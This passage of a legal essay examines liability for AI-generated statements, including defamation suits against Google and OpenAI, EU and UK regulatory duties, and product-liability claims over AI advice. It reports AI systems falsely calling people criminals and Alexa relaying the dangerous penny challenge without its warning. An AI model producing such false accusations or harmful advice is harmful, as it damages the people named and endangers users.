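Google argued that Starbuck hadn't shown who received the answers. He had described two people who asked him about accusations they had seen. He also alleged that Google's AI had admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he was asking the court to trust a number from a system he accused of constant lying. Adams thought it at least possible that the number was right. It is still poor evidence, because a chatbot can make up a user count just as it can make up a criminal conviction. Starbuck will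 need better evidence at trial.

Because both sides treated Starbuck as a public figure for this decision, he must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly ignored that possibility. His strongest argument is that he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 answers. The court doesn't know exactly what the letters said, but a company that keeps repeating a specific accusation after learning that it is false has a much weaker defence.

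Adams's opinion doesn't mention Section 230. Google's motion dealt with publication, malice and damages, and Google accepted for the time being that an AI answer can be defamatory. The decision therefore doesn't support either side on whether Section 230 covers generated text.

Google also argued that its disclaimers warned users not to rely on the answers. Adams left this question for later because she had no evidence of which warnings people had seen. Google cited Walters v. OpenAI, in which a radio host sued over ChatGPT's false claim that he had embezzled money. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because of its warnings. Unlike Adams, that court had evidence of what the warnings said and how the answer's only recipient had read it. The court found that a reasonable reader in his position couldn't have believed the answer.

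A disclaimer can therefore help a defendant in an American court, but it is not a complete defence. It helps most when the reader is a professional who has seen the warning and has reasons to doubt the answer, and much less when a customer searches for a company's name and leaves after reading one sentence.

Claims Journal reports that Starbuck had brought a similar case against Meta and later dropped it, which settled nothing about the law.

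### Wolf River and MacIsaac

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025. PPC Land (2026) reports that the company alleges Google's AI falsely stated that an attorney general had sued it. The claim resembles the publishers' complaint in Munich, but it falls under American law. If the court treats Wolf River as a private claimant, the company may need to prove only that Google was negligent, which is easier than proving actual malice.

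The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario over an AI Overview that he says wrongly called him a sex offender. He alleges that in December 2025 a First Nation cancelled one of his concerts because of it. His claims, like Wolf River's, have not been proven in court.

Canada has no close equivalent of Section 230, so the Ontario case could produce a clearer answer about generated text. In 2011 Canada's Supreme Court held that merely linking to a defamatory page does not count as publishing its contents. Google can rely on that decision to defend an ordinary list of links, but the decision is little help if the accusation appears in an AI Overview above them.

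### Duties to a regulator

All of these claimants had to go to court themselves. Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, by contrast, the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforces a requirement that certain services assess and reduce risks. Ofcom said in November 2024 that an AI tool that searches several websites or databases can count as a search service under the Act.

A search service must take proportionate steps to protect users from illegal content and children from harmful content. The Act's list of content harmful to children includes instructions for stunts that are highly likely to cause serious injury, a description that fits the penny challenge. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

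The Act wouldn't compensate a child who was burned, though. It also wouldn't help the falsely accused gardener much, because "illegal content" means content that involves a criminal offence. Defamation is a civil wrong in Britain, so the gardener would have to sue.

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act limits when a host can be liable to an injured person. The Act also requires very large search engines, including Google's, to assess and reduce risks to society, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover if they fail to do so. In March 2024, without needing a complaint from an injured person, the Commission asked Google and Microsoft how they were managing the risks of generative AI in search, including false information.

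A company can satisfy one kind of rule and break the other. An operator with excellent risk assessments may still have to withdraw a false sentence about a publisher, while an operator with none may be fined before anyone is hurt. The Digital Services Act allows a service's users to seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the Act's duties, but a person defamed by an answer may never have used the service.

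The Munich court also considered the EU's AI Act. It found that the Act gave the publishers only the right to complain to a supervisory authority, in addition to their ordinary legal claims.

### The case against wide liability

If operators were liable for every false or damaging sentence, they would have a reason to give fewer useful answers. Someone who asks whether a builder is reliable might receive only the builder's address and opening hours. Grünecker warns that treating every generated answer as the operator's own statement could encourage "overly restrictive content moderation".

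True criticism would probably be removed too. Suppose 40 customers write that a shop took their money and never delivered, and the shop complains about an AI summary of these reviews. Investigating the complaint could take a lawyer several hours, while deleting the summary takes seconds and costs the operator almost nothing. The shop gains from the deletion, and future customers won't know they missed a warning. PPC Land has reported that German businesses already use the Digital Services Act systematically to remove critical reviews.

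Part of the Munich decision is open to the serious objection that it makes leaving out customer complaints the safest course for an AI search feature. Google had found real complaints about the publishers' service, but the court wanted proof that the accusations were true. A newspaper might interview the customers before printing such a claim, but an AI search feature can't do this for every business.

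Liability could also benefit large companies. Google can employ lawyers to answer complaints in many countries, while a firm with five employees might close after one lawsuit or never offer search. Small operators also often use another company's model, so they would be liable for mistakes they have less power to fix.

These objections are much weaker for invented accusations. Nobody loses access to lawful criticism if an operator removes a claim that appears in no source. Comparing an answer with its own sources after a complaint also takes less work than investigating whether a shop delivered its goods, and a small firm gets fewer complaints than Google. A sensible rule would make operators directly liable for accusations they add and require them to act on specific complaints about accusations they repeat. It would also let them report that people have criticized a business, for example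 by saying that several reviewers complained about late deliveries.

Such a rule would leave some victims worse off than the Munich reasoning does. The gardener would have to find out about the forum post and complain before the operator had to act, and by then some customers would have gone elsewhere.

### When someone is physically hurt

Defamation law covers statements about identifiable people, so it doesn't help someone injured by bad advice such as the penny challenge or a suggestion to mix bleach with vinegar. An injured user would normally have to prove negligence, meaning that the operator owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and thereby caused the injury. The user might also have a claim under product liability, which can apply without proof of carelessness, if the assistant counts as a defective product.

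Courts have been reluctant to apply product liability rules to published information. In 1991 a US appeals court ruled that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia wasn't liable to two readers who had relied on the book, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court reasoned that the ideas in a book aren't a product and that publishers have no general duty to check them. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that inaccurate advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The paper's health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction.

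An assistant's operator could rely on these decisions, but unlike a printed book, an assistant chooses a passage for one person and may cut off the warning. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI continue where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The case later settled. A rule that makes Alexa stop reading after one sentence looks like a design defect, while a false statement about mushrooms looks more like bad information.

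The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Its introduction states that information is not a product, so courts will still have to distinguish the software from the advice it gives.

American claimants must also deal with Section 230, which isn't limited to defamation. For the penny challenge, Amazon could have argued that a news site wrote the instruction. The girl's family could have answered that Alexa left out the warning, which made the instruction dangerous, much like removing "not" from a sentence denying a theft. Neither side had to make these arguments, because the girl wasn't hurt.

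Financial loss can be easier to recover when a company's own chatbot causes it. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement discounts. The airline argued that the correct rules were on another page of its website. The tribunal saw no reason the passenger should have known which part of the site to believe.
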